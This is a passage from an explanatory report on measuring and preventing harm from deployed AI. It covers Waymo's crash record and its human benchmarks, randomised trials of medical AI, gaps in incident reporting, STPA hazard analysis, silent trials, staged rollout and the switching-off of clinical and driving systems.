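The EU's AI Act covers more of the harms in hospitals. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, and design the systems so that people can oversee them, with specific mention of automation bias. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign trained people to oversee them and must monitor how they work. The Act also addresses predictions that influence a system's later inputs, but only where the system continues to learn after its release. That duty may not apply to a model that stays fixed while doctors withdraw treatment from the patients it scores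 poorly.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The duties largely do not apply to cars, because the EU regulates vehicles through separate approval rules.

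A revised EU directive on product liability will cover products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective.

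## Measuring benefit and harm after deployment

Researchers have to compare results with and without a technology to learn whether it injures more people than it protects. Lawsuits and recalls cannot show this because they deal with particular failures. The best evidence comes from Waymo's taxis on the road and from randomised trials in medicine.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

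| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

The biggest gain came in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of 404. Rear-end collisions fell only from 169 to 88, and they make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more serious rear-end collisions of several companies' driverless cars and found that the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other vehicle.

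### How the human benchmark works

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeway driving for both groups. The comparison therefore does not cover the closed freeway lanes that its cars entered in 2026.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers to account for them. The adjusted benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the unadjusted benchmark would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

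Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their citywide average is 2.8. But a taxi fleet that drives 75% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a rate of 5, which is what human drivers would have if they split their miles the same way. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it is.

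The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo's researchers published these methods in peer-reviewed journals. The company releases its data so that others can repeat the calculation, but it chose which comparisons to make.

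### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, tackled the reporting problem differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes that driverless car companies had reported to the government between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

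Waymo cars with no human driver had covered about 50 million miles and were involved in 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. For all crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was about the same as that of human drivers.

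Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective. But Waymo's driverless cars had another 308 crashes that the researchers considered too minor to report, and 139 of those judgments would have to be wrong to erase the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Across all companies, the government's data showed police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers considered too minor to report.

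The human benchmark depends heavily on the method used. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. They covered the whole urban area without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo drives, and they did not add unreported crashes. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo because they left out minor ones. Their figures give a reduction of 76% in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%, so the benefit is large under both methods.

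Neither result applies to other companies. They must report crashes but not mileage, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage.

### Empty cars and extra miles

A driverless taxi often has nobody inside who could get hurt. The car was empty in about half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang examined the more serious crashes of several companies and found that someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

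Jang looked only at how severe crashes were, not at how often they happened, so this result does not mean that 42% of Waymo's benefit disappears. As a rough test, we can estimate the injury rate if every car had carried passengers by multiplying Waymo's rate by 44/28. The result, about 1.05 per million miles, is still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

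Empty cars also add traffic. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports an estimate that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York. A crash rate per mile does not reflect this added traffic, because the empty miles count as safe driving. Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for every mile a passenger travels, so if the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, the 82% reduction in injury crashes shrinks to about 70% per mile of passenger travel.

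Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%. But the threshold depends on what Waymo's trips replace. If they replace car journeys, Waymo could drive more than five miles for each mile replaced and still reduce injury crashes. Trips that replace walks or train journeys add some risk from cars with every mile.

### Why deaths need more miles

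Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has few of them. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six.

Suppose that driverless cars halved the rate of fatal crashes and were involved in three where human drivers would be expected to have six. Human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance, so three would not be convincing evidence that the driverless cars were safer. If the cars also halved injury crashes, from 1,024 to 512, chance could not plausibly explain the fall, because random variation in a count of about 1,000 is typically only about 32, its square root.

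To have an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate, researchers need enough miles for human drivers to have about 26 crashes of the relevant kind:

- Injury crashes: 26 / 3.77 ≈ 7 million miles.
- Fatal crashes: 26 × 45 million ≈ 1.2 billion miles.

A larger benefit is easier to detect. If driverless cars reduced fatal crashes by 80%, about 400 million miles of driving would probably be enough to show it, and Waymo could reach that total before long.

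For now, Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not compare them separately. It expects fewer deaths because its software avoids speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are promising, but a simulation of past crashes cannot include new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

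### Which human driver to compare with

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that this measures how people actually drive, but distinguish that from how well a person could drive. They add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a service safe.

Professional drivers are another natural comparison, since a driverless taxi often replaces one. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's cars were involved in crashes causing death or serious injury 1.5 times as often as New York's for-hire drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) notes that Waymo's rate came from only three crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of them. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light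 when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the line of cars and pushed one into the Waymo. Without that crash, Waymo's rate would have equalled the for-hire drivers' rate.

The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in New York's crash data. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans now calls Waymo's record "encouraging", but still wants companies to compare themselves with professional drivers before receiving a licence. Waymo says no public source gives both the crashes and the mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers in enough detail. A city that already licenses taxis could require their operators to provide this data.

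Some critics, including Zipper (2026), think the overall case for driverless taxis is unsettled. His January article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. He is right that the effect on deaths is still uncertain. For injuries, the IIHS results published six months later make the claim in his title hard to defend for Waymo, though it still applies to companies that do not publish their mileage.

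### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five cars facing the opposite way from the Waymo. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road from between two of the cars. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

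In the crash statistics, this collision is a single minor injury, in a category where Waymo does far better than human drivers. The statistics do not show whether the car should have been going more slowly. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before that point.

Waymo judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the hazard. Critics instead ask what a careful driver would have done before the hazard appeared. After a Waymo car and a student collided near an elementary school, NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the children and the time of day, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

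The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of the same crash. Suppose that a child appears five metres ahead of a car that can slow down by seven metres per second every second. The software reacts in 0.2 seconds and a person in one second. (These figures are invented and do not reconstruct the crash.)

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 17 mph | 7 mph |
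| Attentive person | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Careful person who has slowed down | 10 mph | 8 mph |
| Software that has slowed down | 10 mph | No impact |

The software does much better than an attentive person driving at the same speed, but not better than a person who had already slowed to 10 mph. If it had slowed down too, it would not have hit the child. A model that starts both drivers at 17 mph compares their reactions but not their choice of speed. However, many human drivers would not have slowed to 10 mph, so comparing the car with a driver who did is a stricter standard than comparing it with ordinary traffic. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the collision.

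### Fifty-four trials of medical AI

Medical researchers can often randomly assign patients or clinicians to use AI or not, so they don't need a benchmark built from other people's records. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI in real care, published between 2017 and 2025. They judged the result positive in 40 trials, neutral in nine, mixed in four and negative in one.

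Some trials found substantial benefits. In an Italian trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of colonoscopies when they used software that marks possible polyps, compared with 40.4% without it. In a US trial with 20,506 patients, software identified people who might benefit from discussing their wishes for care in serious illness and prompted clinicians to talk with them. The share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

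Results for prediction and decision support were less consistent. Several tools gave clinicians an alert or a risk score but barely changed what happened next.

| What the software did | Size of the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted emergency dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests | 5,242 calls | Dispatchers recognised 93.7% with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance |
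| Prompted clinicians about HPV vaccination | 5,054 patients | 2.3% completed the course with prompts and 2.2% without |
| Gave clinicians risk scores for surgical patients | 5,071 patients | Clinicians did not clearly predict complications better |

The largest trial, by Wright and colleagues, covered 288,832 clinical interactions in the United States. Its software looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records and suggested that clinicians add them. It identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as usual practice did, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of the alerts, and later measures of the quality of care did not improve significantly. Low acceptance may not fully explain this result, because a doctor may already be treating a patient's diabetes without having entered it in the list of diagnoses. Adding it would then make the record more complete without changing the treatment.

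Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that decision support works better when it is part of the clinical workflow than when it interrupts staff with alerts. They acknowledge that no trial tested this directly, and that the trials with the clearest signs of alert fatigue all took place at US academic medical centres. The two approaches can also be hard to distinguish, since the nudges about serious illness, like alerts, needed a clinician to respond. In addition, the simple alerts in the Saudi sepsis trial appeared to reduce deaths.

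### What a count of trials hides

Ceccarelli and colleagues found positive results in 40 of 54 trials (74%). Their review counts each trial once, whether it had 20 participants or 288,832, and treats more daily steps and fewer deaths alike as successes. The 74% therefore doesn't measure how much AI improves care or how likely a hospital is to benefit from a new tool. The reviewers did not average the effects because the tools, patients and outcomes differed so much.

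The categories can also mislead. In a diabetes prevention trial, 31.7% of people with an AI coach met the main goal, compared with 31.9% of those with a human coach. The review lists this as neutral, but a health service that cannot hire enough coaches might reasonably call it a success. Some positive trials were weak. The review rated 12 of the 54 at high risk of bias and only 16 at low risk. In one of the high-risk trials, pneumonia patients had 38% lower odds of dying within 30 days when doctors had decision support.

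Publication bias could explain some of the positive results. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and half of the tools work. If each trial of a working tool has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, 40 will be positive, plus perhaps one false positive for a tool that doesn't work. If journals publish all 41 positive trials but only a quarter of the other 59, about 73% of published trials will be positive, compared with 41% of all trials. Ceccarelli and colleagues searched a trial registry but kept only trials with posted results, so they could not correct for unreported studies.

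Trials usually record little about the work a tool creates. Only 20 of the 54 trials measured any effect on the organisation, such as staff time, and only two reported costs. Trials can therefore miss harm to other patients whose nurses are busy answering alerts. Follow-up typically lasted about 12 weeks, which is too short to detect most loss of skill or the slow effects of retraining.

### Gaps in crash reports

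Nearly all public data on crashes involving driverless vehicles in the United States come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report them since 2021. The order covers crashes in which automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting a crash just because its software switched off moments earlier. It also covers driver-assistance systems.

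NHTSA designed its crash reporting system to find defects, and researchers have to do a lot of work on the data before they can compare companies or years. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and several companies may report the same crash. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so the number of reports could fall even if cars crashed just as often.

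Other fields are also easy to misread. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one, so selecting only crashes with no operator would return almost nothing but Waymo's. Whether a car was towed is also a poor guide to severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Jang attributes the difference to companies recovering cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is minor.

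Companies also write the crash descriptions. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment that Jang checked, the description mentioned nothing that would have made the crash seem worth reporting to the police. A language model given the descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Human readers might do better, but they would be working from the same text. Descriptions can also omit the most serious part of a crash. Cruise's first report on a crash in which its car dragged a woman left out the dragging.

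Crash data leave out harm that occurs without a collision, such as the effects of blocking an ambulance. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count against the company. Police records of human drivers have the same gap, but it matters more for a fleet whose cars can all stop at once.

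### Harm that hospitals never trace to software

US manufacturers must notify the FDA when they learn that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report such deaths and injuries, while individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These rules cover AI software only if it counts as a device, which excludes much administrative software and some decision support.

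Incident reporting works best when the failure is obvious, as when an infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose. Software that misses a disease usually gives no obvious sign of the error. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked, the doctors who find it later may not know that anyone used AI on the scan. Even if someone reviews the scan, they may record the mistake as the radiologist's.

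Device reports do not show how often the software was used, so ten reports could come from 1,000 scans or from ten million. A hospital that carefully reviews its missed diagnoses may also file more reports than a worse hospital that does not review them.

Hospitals could find more of this harm by monitoring their software, but few have published results from this monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of research on clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but there was little evidence from systems in routine use, and researchers had not agreed on standard measures or on how bad the results must be before a hospital acts.

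## Finding hazards before and during deployment

Crash reports and device reports reveal harm only after it has happened. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out before an accident. In many traditional methods, engineers list the parts that might break, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the estimates into a probability of an accident.

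These methods are little help when a problem arises without any part breaking. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once halted a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed, but every rental car parked on a moving ferry met that condition, so nobody could drive them off at the other end.

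Leveson instead treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. She defines a controller as a person, an organisation or a piece of software that gives commands and receives feedback on their effects. A driver controls a car, and a manager who sets the length of the driver's shift controls the driver. Accidents happen when these commands fail to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause this failure, but so can a late message or a rule that does not fit the situation.

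### Analysing one command

Analysts could apply Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a driverless car that has stopped and needs a remote helper's approval to proceed.

They begin with losses, which can be anything the people affected consider unacceptable. Here, someone could suffer an injury, or an ambulance could arrive late. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses:

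- The car enters a space that a person or another vehicle is about to use.
- The car stands where other vehicles need to pass.

Analysts can turn a hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it, as in "the car must not stand where other vehicles need to pass". These constraints can conflict, since a car that never moved would hit nobody but would block the road. "The helper is distracted" does not belong on the list of hazards because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook others.

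Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Staffing, training, wording of the car's questions | Waiting times, incident reports |
| Remote helper | Approval to proceed | Live video, the car's question |
| Driving software | Steering and braking | Cameras and other sensors |

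They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe.

| Approval to proceed is | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The junction is clear, but no helper answers | The car blocks an ambulance |
| Given when wrong | A helper approves while a school bus is loading | The car hits a child |
| Badly timed | A pedestrian steps out after the helper checks the video but before the reply arrives | The car hits the pedestrian |
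| Held too long or ended too soon | A lorry blocks the car for a minute, and the car then acts on the old approval | The car enters a junction that is no longer clear |

Missing approvals held up cars during the San Francisco blackout, and a wrong answer preceded the school bus violation in Austin. Duration matters only for a command that remains in force, so if approval is a single message, the analysts would list "cancel approval" as a separate command and consider what happens if it arrives too late.

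Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories of unsafe command as provably complete. The categories don't cover the situations in which those commands occur, so analysts can still overlook situations involving school buses. The handbook also warns against omitting an unsafe command because a safeguard exists. An analyst would still have to consider what happens if a car follows a helper's dangerous advice, even though companies say their cars would ignore it.

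Finally, the analysts look for causes and turn them into requirements. For the approval given beside a school bus, they might find these:

| Possible cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The video is several seconds old | The car rejects approvals based on old images |
| The question combines two conditions | Each question covers one condition |
| Managers reward only fast answers | Managers also check how many answers were wrong |

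They also look for ways the right decision could go wrong later. For example, a helper might refuse permission, but the connection might drop and the software might treat the lack of a reply as approval.

The requirement about old images needs to specify a maximum age. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds, so an approval based on images three seconds old could send the car towards somebody who does not appear in them.

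*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), an analysis of a Level 4 car, identifies remote operation as an important source of unsafe commands. But it concentrates on conditions around the vehicle and does not examine operators' mistakes.

### Adapting the method to machine learning

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three machine learning systems: a sepsis alert for premature babies in the Netherlands, software that sets insulin doses in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams covering each system's development and use. They found the method needed only modest changes, and wrote a guide for people without training in safety engineering.

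Several of the hazards arose in the interactions between teams. The people who build a model often use data that another group collected earlier, with no way for the two groups to tell each other about problems. A doctor who does not understand why the sepsis alert went off might order the wrong test. The analysis also showed that control between doctor and software can reverse. A doctor normally decides how to use an alert, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, the software constrains the doctor.

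One unsafe decision Rismani and colleagues identified was to give the sepsis model inputs that reveal whether clinicians already suspect sepsis. The first Epic sepsis model had this fault. Researchers already knew about such errors by 2024, so the example does not show that STPA would have caught Epic's error in time. Rismani and colleagues did not compare their results with those of another method or follow the systems to see which hazards led to harm.

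*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) also applies STPA, to a robot that assists with breast screening. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI models, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that badly timed commands may be especially hard to prevent where people and AI act at different speeds. Uber's test operator in Tempe had that problem, because the alarm came too late to help her.

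### Whether analysts find the right hazards

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Finding the cause of a real accident is a better test than counting hazards, since a long list may contain many that do not matter. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and they refer readers to their own workshops for the evidence.

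According to a presentation by Kim, Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything identified in its earlier fault tree analysis, as well as design flaws, software errors and dangerous interactions. These comparisons mostly concern engineered machines, whereas a hospital ward has far more people who can improvise.

Independent tests have been less favourable to STPA. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two other methods on reliability (whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis) and validity (how well the results matched a reference). STPA produced the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and not significantly different from those of the other methods.

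Leveson's related method, CAST, is for investigating accidents after they happen. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 experts use CAST and two other methods. The experts agreed with one another significantly more when they used CAST, but agreement was still weak to moderate. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), the same three methods fell short of a reference analysis by experts.

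One remedy is to use several analysts. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a similar method and found that individuals did poorly but pooling their results significantly improved validity. If each analyst independently found 40% of the hazards, three would together find 78%. Analysts with the same training probably miss many of the same hazards, so adding a nurse or a firefighter to a team of two engineers may help more than adding a third engineer. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to list causes, meant to guide beginners and expose gaps.

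None of these studies measured whether STPA prevents injuries. Serious accidents are too rare for a small trial to show a difference, but researchers could more easily test STPA's predictions. A hospital group could analyse ten tools before switching them on, seal the results, and check two years later how many of the problems that arose the analysis had identified.

### Silent trials

A hazard analysis can identify what might go wrong, but not how often it will. In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients' data, but clinicians cannot see its output, so the trial can expose faults in the live data without affecting anyone's treatment.

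*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested software that predicts from ultrasound images which babies' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. At the chosen threshold, the software flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 that had no obstruction.

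The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right. But when the team added age and side to the model, AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The developers had trained the model on JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. Once the team saved them as JPEGs, AUROC recovered to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and its AUROC was 0.91 in another silent trial.

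That second trial also showed more realistically how useful the software was. Sensitivity was 97% and specificity 54%, so only about one in five flagged kidneys had an obstruction. The team checked for bias and found that sensitivity in girls was 100%, but the girls had only six obstructed kidneys. A model with a true sensitivity of 61% would still detect all six about one time in twenty.

Besides accuracy, silent trials can check whether the data are available, whether the software runs reliably and whether results arrive in time for staff to act, according to *STEP* (2026). In practice, most researchers have measured accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials and relatively little discussion of how people would use the tools. No formal guidelines exist yet, but an international project is preparing some, according to the University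 of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts, because staff do not receive any during the trial. It also cannot reveal a self-fulfilling prediction, because the prediction has not yet changed any decisions. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which can measure both effects but are expensive.

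### Local validation and its cost

Local validation means testing a model on an institution's own patients or roads before relying on it there. It can use stored records or a silent trial. Different health systems needed very different alert thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model, which shows why local validation is necessary. Britain's National Health Service used a silent trial to choose the settings for software that reads chest X-rays and to prepare its formal safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap.

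Small hospitals find it hardest to fill that gap. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% and a hospital wants to measure it to within ten percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. It needs about 60 true cases. If 4% of patients have the condition, that takes 1,500 patients. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a month sees that many in nine days, but one with 250 needs six months. If 0.5% of patients have the condition, the smaller hospital needs four years.

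A silent trial needs enough patients, but Kwong and colleagues also list expertise, data storage and funding among its requirements. A small hospital could share the work with similar hospitals, but the pooled result may hide a problem at one of them, such as images in the wrong format. Each hospital would still need to check briefly that its own data reach the model correctly, which takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity.

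Cities face a different difficulty, because companies hold the data and the state often decides where driverless cars may drive. A fire department can still analyse its own commands, such as a request for the cars to leave an area, and neighbouring cities can share much of that work because they deal with the same fleets. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends shared infrastructure for small businesses and governments that deploy AI.

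### Design with front-line staff

Staff can often identify hazards that do not appear in the data. The *STPA Handbook* describes a flight simulator at an Austrian university whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Pilots feel the nose dip slightly when a real aircraft stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so they pressed the pedals harder and for longer. The remedy was to give them that feedback, rather than to blame them or buy stronger pedals.

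In hospitals, the evidence for involving staff comes mostly from case studies. Clinicians helped design the TREWS sepsis alerts, and Duke changed its training after listening to its nurses, but neither project had a comparison group without staff involvement. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* studied 14 participants in one intensive care unit, and acknowledges that the unit's leaders may have influenced who took part. Such a study can reveal a problem that designers missed, but it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

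It is cheaper to consult staff than to run a large trial, though a nurse who spends an afternoon with designers needs someone to cover her patients. A small hospital may also find consultation easier to arrange than statistical testing, because consultation doesn't require data specialists.

### Expanding in stages

An organisation can introduce a tool on one ward, or in one neighbourhood, and expand only if it works there. This shows how people respond to the tool, which a silent trial cannot do, and limits how many people a fault can hurt.

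*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined how hospitals introduced models that predict when patients will deteriorate. Half of the groups ran a small trial first, lasting ten months on average. Every group that reported lower mortality had run one. The trials may not have caused the lower mortality, because better-funded hospitals may be more able both to run trials and to improve care in other ways. Silent evaluations were about as common among the groups that reported lower mortality (75%) as among all groups (71%).

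Small deployments can miss rare problems. If a company completes 10,000 trips without an incident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. At half a million trips a week, that rate would mean 150 incidents a week.

Some problems appear only at scale, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests did in San Francisco. Before adding cars, a company could simulate a surge of requests and measure how long its staff take to answer. Hospitals could do the same with alerts before extending a tool from one ward to twenty.

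### Limits on where and when a system runs

An operator can restrict a system to the conditions in which it works well. For example, a hospital might use Epic's second sepsis model only in its emergency department if the model performs poorly in intensive care. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on how they respond to closed lanes.

Such limits prevent harm from known weaknesses with little extra equipment, although patients or passengers outside them lose any benefit. They work only if a person or the software can detect when conditions have changed. For example, a car cannot follow a rule against driving in floods if it cannot detect a flood. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the limits for remotely operated cars on whether they can reach a safe stop. This would exclude a road with no shoulder even if the car could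 drive along it well, because a lost connection there could leave the car in a traffic lane.

### Monitoring outcomes and switching off

After deployment, an organisation needs to monitor what happens to people, because a model's accuracy can improve while patients do worse. A hospital might track deaths and time to treatment, and a taxi company might track how often its cars obstruct emergency crews.

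It also has to decide in advance which results should lead to action. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes automatic triggers, such as returning to an earlier version of a model if the share of cases it misses differs too much between groups of patients. The proposal has no outcome data, and small hospitals would have trouble using it because they have too few cases. If a model's true miss rate is 20% in each of two groups, and each group has 30 cases a year, the measured rates would differ by more than five percentage points in about 60% of years by chance alone. With 3,000 cases in each group, that would almost never happen.

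A trigger is little use unless somebody has the authority to switch the system off. Leveson and Thomas point out that letting several people stop an operation directly is faster than going through a chain of command, but each person may assume another will do it. A hospital could let the senior nurse on any shift suspend a tool, but require a committee's approval to restart it.

Switching off an AI system can itself be unsafe. If nurses have stopped making their own checks for sepsis, patients may be worse off when the alerts stop. Suspending Waymo's service in San Francisco did not remove the cars already on the road. An organisation therefore needs a plan for what staff will do without the system, and should practise it.

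Hospitals sometimes switch models off, as staff did with a sepsis model during the pandemic. Reviews often recommend planning how to retire a model or return to an earlier version, according to El Arab and colleagues. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### How much harm one analysis can cover

Hazard analysis can become too large to finish. Suppose the safety of a helper's approval depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark and whether a school bus is nearby. These combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. The approval can be unsafe in four ways, so this one command produces 4,096 cases. Ten more conditions would multiply that by 1,024. Analysts avoid much of this by grouping similar situations, but *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*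 (2025) still calls the growth a major limitation.

Leveson and Thomas say STPA costs much less than traditional hazard analysis, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and too slow for rapid software development. Both can be right, because aircraft manufacturers already pay for lengthy safety analysis and many software developers do not. The paper proposes using language models to help, which could reduce the writing, but people would still have to judge which suggested hazards matter.

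Including social harms makes the task larger still. Rismani and colleagues include losses of privacy, autonomy and diversity, and *E-LENS* (2025) includes fairness and reputation. The method allows this because a loss can be anything the people affected find unacceptable. But the *STPA Handbook* recommends no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, and that limit will be hard to keep to if the list has to cover every effect on society.

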